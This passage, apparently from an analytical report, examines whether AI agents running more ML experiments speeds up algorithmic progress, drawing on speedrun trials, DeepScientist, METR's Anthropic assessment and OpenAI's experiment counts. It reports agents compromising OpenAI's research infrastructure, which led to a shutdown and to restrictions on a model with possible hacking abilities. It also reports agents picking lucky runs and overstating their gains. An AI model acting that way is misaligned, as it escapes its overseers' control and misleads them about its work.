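| GPT-5.5 | 185 | 8% | 56 | 0 | 0.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ran more than three times as many experiments as Opus 5 but saved a third fewer steps. Across all sessions with a listed experiment count, the number of experiments has a correlation of about 0.69 with progress. This correlation overstates the effect of volume because Prime Intellect compared the sessions after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising, so good early results also led to more experiments.

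Comparing models at the same number of experiments avoids this problem. Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led, and the ranking was almost the same as at equal time. The gap between models therefore came largely from how much each one gained per experiment.

Progress slowed in every session in the table. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and about 37 a day after that. Opus 4.8 slowed the least, from 110 steps on the first day to about 81 a day afterward. Some slowing was inevitable, because the agents could begin with well-known methods that the starting design lacked.

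A difference as small as the 44 steps between the Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 sessions in the table could be due to chance. Two sessions with the same model and software typically ended up 54 steps apart after 24 hours, and 43 apart after 100 experiments. If results are normally distributed, the best of three sessions would be about 40 steps better than the average one, so the published results make most models look better than they would in a typical session.

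### What the better agents did with their experiments

The models mostly found similar ideas, and no session produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect attributes the differences between models to how the agents ran and interpreted their experiments. Weaker models rejected whole families of ideas after one run, or mistook bugs in their own code for evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful method called row normalisation because its code scaled the values wrongly.

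Stronger models repeated borderline tests with three random seeds and used the full eight only when the result justified the extra runs. They also retested ideas after the design had changed, and one late retest saved 31 steps. Opus 5 returned to an optimizer setting it had already tuned and set a new record with it. Fable 5 took changes that had each made the design worse alone and tried them in pairs that improved it.

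An idea's value depends on the rest of the design, so each improvement can make some rejected ideas worth trying again. A longer record of past experiments therefore gives a capable agent more ideas to revisit, which can slow the decline in returns. If ideas had fixed values, an agent would learn nothing by retesting a change that had clearly failed.

The better agents also removed components that had stopped helping. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind an earlier record after a new form of normalisation made them useless. The May agents had rarely done this without prompting.

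Noise control made individual experiments more informative. The instructions slightly overestimated the random variation between runs. In 62 of about 100 sessions, the agent measured this variation itself, and these sessions were concentrated near the top of the ranking. In 42, the agent also found that results varied slightly even when it repeated a design with the same seed, but much less than when it changed the seed. It could therefore compare two designs on the same seed and detect smaller improvements with the same number of runs. Stronger models may be more likely to do all these things, so the ranking doesn't show how much noise control contributed by itself.

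Sometimes an agent could avoid a training run by testing its code on a simple mathematical problem. Kimi K3 found and repaired a fault in its SOAP code this way, which greatly improved the next training run, though SOAP still did worse than Muon. Such tests could also mislead, as when a change that made one of Muon's calculations almost perfectly accurate slightly worsened the language model.

Agents can differ even more in how many attempts they need. Bicker (2026) reports in *Aster* that an agent set a speedrun record and works over 20 times faster than earlier systems because it makes fewer attempts. This is a developer's claim about its own product, but if it is accurate, a company could use such an agent to make faster progress while running fewer experiments.

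### METR's agents and the expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR reported on six agents, each using a different model, that had tried to improve record 78 of the timed speedrun. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and use 32 H100 chips at once. In most sessions, about 70–90% of the cost went to experiments and the rest to running the AI model.

All six agents appeared to make progress. METR then tested each claimed improvement by rerunning the solution at least 40 times. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, which means these agents had selected lucky runs. In these reruns, Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. Their separate changes had seemed to add up to about 2% and 1.6%, so the better agents also overestimated their progress.

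The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the two agents' ideas worth merging into the shared code. Those ideas accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, leaving usable gains of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. The maintainer rejected changes that fitted the target too closely, such as stopping at the first check where the error reached the target. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, most of them variations on a few settings. Its most admired idea, a faster way of loading data, came from studying how long each training step took.

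To compare agents with people, METR proposes the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and people would achieve the same gain. Below that budget, the agent achieves more. At the estimated human cost of $2,500 per 1% gain, the horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Those budgets would pay for about 22 and 15 hours of human work at $150 an hour.

METR also calculated the horizon for other estimates of the human cost. An agent at its horizon has achieved as much as people would have for the same money, so dividing the horizon by the human cost of a 1% gain gives the agent's percentage gain at that budget.

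| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain at that budget | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

METR describes the newer models' gains as roughly log-linear into the thousands of dollars, meaning that each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount. The table fits that description only at lower budgets. Each doubling added about 0.25 percentage points for Opus 4.8 up to $3,300, but only about 0.06 after that. GPT-5.5 gained about 0.2 points per doubling up to $2,300 and almost nothing afterwards. METR spent less than $14,400, so that figure is based on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have found nothing more.

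METR thinks its setup encouraged wasteful experiments and that a better setup would cost much less. It doubts that a better setup would greatly change the horizon or the largest speed-up the agents achieved. If so, most of the experiments in the second half of each session contributed very little.

### DeepScientist

*DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent system that searched for better methods in three areas outside language-model training: identifying which agent caused a group of AI agents to fail, generating text faster, and detecting AI-written text. The system proposed about 5,000 ideas. An AI reviewer scored them for usefulness, quality and how much researchers might learn from testing them, and the system tested about 1,100 of the most promising on 16 H800 GPUs.

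Only 21 ideas led to progress, or 1.9% of the ideas tested and 0.4% of those proposed. The search used over 20,000 GPU-hours, or nearly 1,000 per success. The gains varied so much that the number of successes is a poor measure of their value. Accuracy at finding the cause of failure rose from 16.7% to 47.5% in one setting, but text generation became only 1.9% faster.

Choosing which ideas to test made a large difference. When Weng and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen ideas in each area, practically none worked. If random ideas had been as good as the selected ones, about six of the 300 should have worked, and the chance of finding none would have been only 0.3%. But if 0.4% of random ideas worked, a sample of 300 would still contain no successes more than a quarter of the time. The test is therefore evidence that selection helped, but it doesn't show that the rejected ideas were worthless.

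Human experts examined 300 of the failed experiments and found that about 60% had ended early because of errors in the code. At that rate, about 650 of the 1,100 experiments revealed almost nothing about the ideas they were meant to test. If those ideas were as good as the others, error-free code would have raised the number of successes from 21 to about 50 with no extra experiments.

Weng and colleagues also varied the number of GPUs in a week-long experiment. They assigned each GPU a different weakness of an existing method and let the parallel searches share their results. Four GPUs produced one success and 16 produced 11. Weng and colleagues call this near-linear. Eleven times as many successes from four times as many GPUs is well above proportional, but the counts are too small to rule out a proportional relationship. If successes were proportional to GPUs, a split at least this uneven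 would occur about 27% of the time.

The result is still some evidence against heavy overlap. If quadrupling the GPUs only doubled the expected number of successes, the chance of such an uneven split would be about 5%. Giving every GPU a different problem probably helped, but a laboratory can do that only while it has enough separate problems.

### Low and high fruit

Cunningham and Shetty explain the limits of agents by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, but slowly. An agent picks quickly but reaches only the lower ones. The share of apples remaining is

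h·e^(−a·x − b·y) + (1 − h)·e^(−a·x)

Here h is the share within the agent's reach, x is spending on people and y is spending on agents. The constants a and b set how fast people and agents find apples. Agent spending appears only in the first term, so it alone cannot bring the remaining share below 1 − h.

Suppose a tree has 100 equally valuable apples and an agent can reach 30. Spending is in units of $10,000, with a = 0.05 and b = 1. In the last column, a new model that can reach 50 apples replaces the agent after $50,000 of spending.

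| Total spending | Apples picked by people alone | Apples picked by the first agent alone | Apples picked with a new model after $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 4.9 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| $20,000 | 9.5 | 25.9 | 25.9 |
| $50,000 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 29.8 |
| $60,000 | 25.9 | 29.9 | 42.6 |
| $100,000 | 39.3 | 30.0 | 49.9 |
| $200,000 | 63.2 | 30.0 | 50.0 |

The first $10,000 spent on the agent yields 19 apples, but spending beyond $50,000 yields almost none. People overtake this first agent at about $71,000, its expenditure horizon. The new model produces another burst of apples, then also plateaus.

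A laboratory gets the most from its money by switching from the agent to people before that point, when the next dollar would return the same from either. Here that happens after about $21,000, when the agent has picked 26 apples. A second run of the same agent adds less than the first because most of the low apples are already gone. People, by contrast, keep picking a constant share of the apples that remain.

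Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smoother than it does in the table, because companies release new models often and human discoveries create new opportunities for agents. A company could therefore see steady progress as it ran more experiments, even if each model soon reached its limit. If the company stopped improving its models, extra experiments would bring much less progress.

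### Do agents reach a plateau?

METR's results fit the model fairly well. The two oldest models found no real improvements, while newer ones made quick gains that nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. The August trial also shows large jumps between generations. In the first 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol saved more than twice as many steps as GPT-5.5, Opus 5 more than twice as many as Opus 4.8, and Kimi K3 three times as many as Kimi K2.7.

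But these jumps would also occur if better models searched faster and had no fixed limit. The two explanations imply different results later in a session. If gains are log-linear, progress per experiment declines but each doubling of the budget still brings a similar improvement, whereas if gains plateau, further doublings eventually bring no improvement.

Fable 5's session provides a partial test of the apple-picking curve. If its progress followed that curve, the 280 steps saved after one day and 564 after 8.7 days imply a limit of about 565. Fewer than 31 steps would have remained after a little over four days, so the late retest that saved 31 steps would have had to come before then. Prime Intellect doesn't say when it happened. Log-linear gains of about 91 steps per doubling of time would fit the same two totals, so the totals alone aren't enough to tell which curve is right.

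The simple model fails more clearly in the May trial. Both agents improved by about 90 to 110 steps between the second and third sessions, after people published new methods, even though neither agent's underlying model had changed. Human discoveries had raised the agents' limit, which is fixed in the equation. Retesting can have a similar effect, because a change that was useless in one design may become useful in the next.

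An agent working on a fixed set of ideas will therefore probably plateau, but how soon depends on the agent and on the supply of new ideas. For the best models in August, progress had slowed after several days and hundreds of experiments but had not clearly stopped.

### Small models, clear scores and remembered answers

Agents may do well in a public contest partly because they have seen the answers in their training data. METR found direct evidence of this when it started agents from record 12 (November 2024). Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements and named a method from record 14. METR dropped those results and moved the starting point to record 78, where no model showed knowledge of later records. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train models on the speedrun itself.

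Models in the August trial had no internet access, but they could still use what they had learned in training. Newer models may have been trained on more recent papers, which would exaggerate the jump between generations and the gains on the first day. Reusing known methods would also make early experiments look more productive than a search for unknown methods could be.

Experiments in the contests also take unusually little compute and are unusually easy to judge. The speedrun's model is small, and a single number shows whether a change helped. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from its trial would work in larger models, and the maintainer who reviewed METR's agents thought their tuning was less useful for other models than typical human contributions are.

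Weng and colleagues consider a hit rate of 1–3% impractical for research as compute-intensive as training large models. Whether they are right depends on how much compute each experiment uses. At a hit rate of 2%, each success takes about 50 experiments. If each experiment uses one seven-hundredth of the final run's compute, as in Hugging Face's experiments for SmolLM3, a success takes about 7% of the final run's compute. If each uses a tenth, a success takes five times the final run's compute.

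## Reading AI companies' reports of rising experiment counts

AI companies now publish figures on how much code their researchers write, how long their agents work and how many experiments each person completes. The implications of a rising experiment count for algorithmic progress depend mainly on why it rose, and the companies have published little about the reasons.

### OpenAI's experiment counts

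OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use AI agents. The number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026, and in August it was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI also said that its available compute had grown significantly since 2025, but the text gives no figures for the growth in experiments or compute.

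Growth in compute alone could explain a large rise in experiment counts. At the growth rates Ho and Whitfill give for AI laboratories, research compute per employee rises about 1.6-fold a year. A laboratory that kept its experiments the same size could therefore report about 60% more experiments per employee each year without help from agents.

The average number of experiments per active experimenter can also move in the opposite direction from the total. Suppose 100 people run 20 experiments each, and agents then enable another 100 colleagues to run 5 each. The total rises from 2,000 to 2,500, but the average falls from 20 to 12.5. If the occasional experimenters stopped, the average would rise while the total fell.

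The record also came at an unusual time. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. From then until August 6, most of the compute for reinforcement-learning experiments on its newest models, the Astra class, went to testing safety and security improvements. On August 7, OpenAI restricted Astra further because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. Total compute use in these workloads hardly changed even though researchers were doing different work with it, and an experiment count can fail to show the same kind of change.

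By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this measures how long agents run, rather than how many discoveries or successful experiments they produce. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. OpenAI cautions that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its activity figures. As agents take over some tasks, those hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Compute may also limit progress more as other bottlenecks ease.

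OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up with the same main title, lists lines of code changed, research experiments and a capability index under "outputs", although experiments are an input to progress in the idea production function. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March.

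Experiments grew much more slowly than the use of agents, according to Grendel1209 (2026), a pseudonymous reader of OpenAI's charts. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, the writer estimated that researchers' use of coding tools and tokens had grown by about 900% since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled out. The writer thought a naive reading of the code chart would suggest an eightfold gain in productivity.

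If writing code had been the main limit on experiments, so much extra code should have led to many more experiments. The plateau suggests that something else, such as compute or researchers' attention, is now the main limit. The plateau doesn't show that progress stalled, because researchers may have run larger or better-designed experiments, or used agents for work that doesn't end in an experiment.

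### What a doubling implies

Suppose experiments per researcher double while the number of researchers, and the thinking they put in, stays the same. The effect on progress depends on how much useful information the extra experiments provide. Let X be the total amount of that information compared with before. If experiments have two thirds of the weight in research effort and thinking has one third, the rate of algorithmic progress changes by a factor of

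[(2/3)·X^ρ + 1/3]^(λ/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes X^(2λ/3). The table applies the formula to several causes of the same doubling, using values of X assumed for illustration.

| Why experiments per researcher doubled | X | Rate of progress, λ = 0.5, σ = 1 | λ = 0.5, σ = 0.5 | λ = 1, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the compute, with runs of the same size | 2.0 | 1.26× | 1.22× | 1.59× |
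| Runs half as large, each 80% as informative | 1.6 | 1.17× | 1.15× | 1.37× |
| Runs half as large, each 40% as informative | 0.8 | 0.93× | 0.93× | 0.86× |
| Hardware busy 80% of the time instead of 40% | 2.0 | 1.26× | 1.22× | 1.59× |
| Extra agent runs, each a tenth as informative | 1.1 | 1.03× | 1.03× | 1.07× |

The same doubling could therefore speed up progress by 59% or slow it down. At this scale, σ makes little difference to the results unless it is close to zero.

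A company can run more experiments by adding compute or by leaving its hardware idle less often. It can keep buying chips, but once its hardware is busy 80% of the time, it can't double its experiments again by reducing idle time. Reducing idle time could still bring a useful one-time gain at low cost, for example if agents restarted failed runs overnight.

A company that halves the size of its experiments can run twice as many with the same compute. This speeds up progress only if each experiment remains more than half as informative as before. If each is less than half as informative, progress slows, even though the company can report twice as many experiments.

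The last row assumes that the agents' runs are small enough not to displace any of the researchers' own experiments. If they displaced a fifth of those, the company would need 1.2 agent runs for every experiment it used to run to reach the same doubled count. X would then be 0.8 + 0.12, or 0.92. With a λ of 0.5 and a σ of 1, progress would slow by about 3%.

All these figures describe the immediate change in the rate of algorithmic progress, and any speed-up will fade if β is above zero. If agents also did more of the thinking, the gains would be larger.

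### From faster engineering to faster progress

Speeding up one activity can speed up overall progress by much less. In 2026, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that AI made engineering about 1.6 times as fast at AI companies but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain was smaller because AI helped less with work other than engineering, experiments still needed compute, and about half of normal progress came from growing compute anyway.

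Part of this calculation is easy to reproduce. Kwa (2026), a post by a METR researcher, quotes a rule from Greenblatt that research speed is roughly proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. If all research labour became 1.6 times as productive, research would speed up by a factor of 1.6^0.55, or about 1.3. If research accounts for half of progress, the overall pace rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.3, or 1.15 times its old level, which is the bottom of Greenblatt's range. Allowing for the smaller speed-up in other work would lower this figure further, so Greenblatt's estimate must use a milder discount somewhere.

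Kwa applies similar reasoning to a much larger figure from Anthropic, which reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, their total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83, in Kwa's simplest model.

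That result hardly depends on how easily code can replace other research work. If the two are hard to substitute, researchers would shift time away from coding, so they could only have produced 8 times as much code if AI had made coding itself far faster. The time this freed would also be worth more elsewhere. If code is a good substitute, a smaller speed-up is enough, because researchers would spend more of their time coding. The two effects nearly cancel for an eightfold rise, and Kwa's estimate stays within about 3% of 2.83 for values of σ between 0.5 and 2. (This σ concerns coding and other work, not compute and labour.)

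The quality of the code is a bigger problem. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI added more lines per completed task. Kwa estimates the increase at a factor of 1.83, with wide uncertainty. After adjusting for this, and for AI helping most with low-stakes code, Kwa gets a researcher speed-up of 1.84 to 2.08. Researchers may also write things they would not have bothered with before, such as an interactive display of their project's tasks. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

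Experiments can lose value for the same reason. When an agent makes a run twenty times easier to set up, researchers have reason to launch runs with only a twentieth of the value they used to require. Those runs are still useful if researchers choose them sensibly and the chips would otherwise sit idle, but counting them exaggerates their value, much as counting lines of code does.

Under Greenblatt's rule, Kwa's 2.83-fold gain in researcher output would make research about 1.77 times as fast. If research drives half of progress, the original eightfold rise in code would then make models improve 1.4 times as fast. Correcting for verbose or barely useful code would lower that figure.

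### What capability measures show

Capability indexes measure results, but their scores reflect larger training runs as well as better algorithms. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Models without reasoning have improved by 6 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

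A single change in method more than doubled the pace of the index, which fits a thick-tailed distribution of ideas. After that change the index followed a straight line, so its pace did not rise further over the period Epoch fitted.

The index is too imprecise to show a modest effect from extra experiments. Suppose a company doubles its compute for experiments and its algorithms improve 26% faster, as in the first row of the table. If algorithms drive half of progress, the index would rise by about 15.8 points in a year instead of 14. Epoch's 90% intervals for the scores of leading reasoning models from 2024 and 2025 are about 3 to 5 points wide, so the difference could easily go unnoticed in one year of data.

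METR found a much larger change at Anthropic. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which summarizes METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For the assessment, published in November, METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

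The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. It also notes that models now score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's tests, and that the index covers only well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

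METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before under the 1.9-fold estimate, and about 1.3 times as fast under the 1.4-fold estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The 1.3 figure is close to the top of that range, and the 1.7 figure is well above it.

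Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that labour has roughly doubled the pace while compute kept growing at its usual rate, and that this rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute would hold research back. For example, with compute at two thirds of the weight and a σ of 0.5, even unlimited labour could raise research effort only 1.5-fold, less than the 1.7-fold speed-up METR's figures imply.

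Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later. Part of the acceleration may have come from progress becoming easier, especially in reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. If so, Anthropic would have improved faster even with the same number of experiments.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could accelerate competitors. The redacted material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR found no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but the supporting analysis is redacted. If published, that analysis would probably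 be the most direct public evidence on returns to research at a leading AI company.

METR received no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. Anthropic offered one member of the team a job during the period. The member declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. These arrangements make the judgement more credible, but they can't replace the missing data.

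### When experiments rise and progress does not

Suppose a laboratory doubles its experiments from 500 to 1,000 a month but still confirms only 10 improvements a month, each about as large as before. Its hit rate has fallen from 2% to 1%. That could mean good ideas have become harder to find or that the extra experiments overlap with the others.

The laboratory can find out by temporarily going back to 500 experiments. If overlap was the problem, it should again confirm close to 10 improvements a month, because it will have mainly dropped duplicates. If the remaining ideas are worse, it will confirm about 5. An easier check is to count the experiments in the log that tested a change another team was testing at the same time.

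Other explanations leave different traces.

| Explanation | Figure to check | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas have become harder to find | Confirmed improvements per experiment after volume returns to its old level | Still low |
| Experiments overlap | Same figure, and the share of experiments that repeat a current test | Hit rate recovers, and many tests are repeats |
| Another input is scarce | Waiting time before each stage of research | A growing queue at one stage |
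| Improvements have not yet reached a model | Compute the latest internal design needs to reach a fixed score | Falling, while released models improve no faster |

A queue of experiments waiting for chips indicates a shortage of compute, while a pile of finished runs that nobody has decided what to do with indicates a shortage of judgement. There is some evidence for the second. OpenAI found that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful.

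The delay between finding an improvement and releasing it is easy to underestimate. Suppose a company releases a major model every six months and fixes the design three months before release. An improvement that researchers confirm just before the deadline reaches users in three months, while one that just misses it takes nine, for an average of six. On that schedule, improvements from OpenAI's record August would reach a released model around February 2027, or later if researchers needed time to confirm them.

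Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the company made one jump, with the release of Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Even internal models lag behind research, so the compute needed to reach a fixed score with the latest design is a better guide to progress.

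A company's index may also miss progress because its models already score near the top of the tests. Harder tests would reveal that progress. Before looking for any of these causes, the company should check that its earlier improvements were real. If it has only recently begun re-validating improvements, the number it reports can fall while its actual progress speeds up.

### Early sign or mere activity

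One reason to watch experiment counts is that they are available early. A company can count experiments every month, but it learns how good its next large model is only after training it. A rising count can also show that agents have removed a practical obstacle. OpenAI reports that attendance fell during 2026 at several teams' help sessions for researchers with broken experiments, and that one team stopped holding them. Researchers who spend less time repairing infrastructure can test ideas sooner, which would allow more rounds of experiments and more experiments in each round.

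Anthropic's code figures are a partial precedent. According to Kwa, code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. METR's estimate of faster progress covers much the same period. Someone who inferred acceleration from the rising code count would have been right about the direction but far off on the size. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so the match in timing doesn't prove that the extra code produced it.

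The argument against treating a rising experiment count as a sign of progress is that running experiments now takes little effort. An agent can launch hundreds of variations on a few settings, and a company that treats the count as a target can raise it by splitting large experiments into small ones. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, and the same caution makes sense for experiment counts. The arrival of reasoning models also shows that one good idea can matter more than thousands of routine tests.

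OpenAI's November figures show a near-plateau in experiments per researcher, which Grendel1209 treats as evidence against METR's conclusion. Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, OpenAI should show large gains too. But the number of experiments may not measure progress well. If agents mainly help researchers choose better experiments or learn more from each result, progress could speed up while the count stays flat.

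Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" by how fast capabilities improve, so running more experiments would not meet the threshold by itself. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), capabilities must improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
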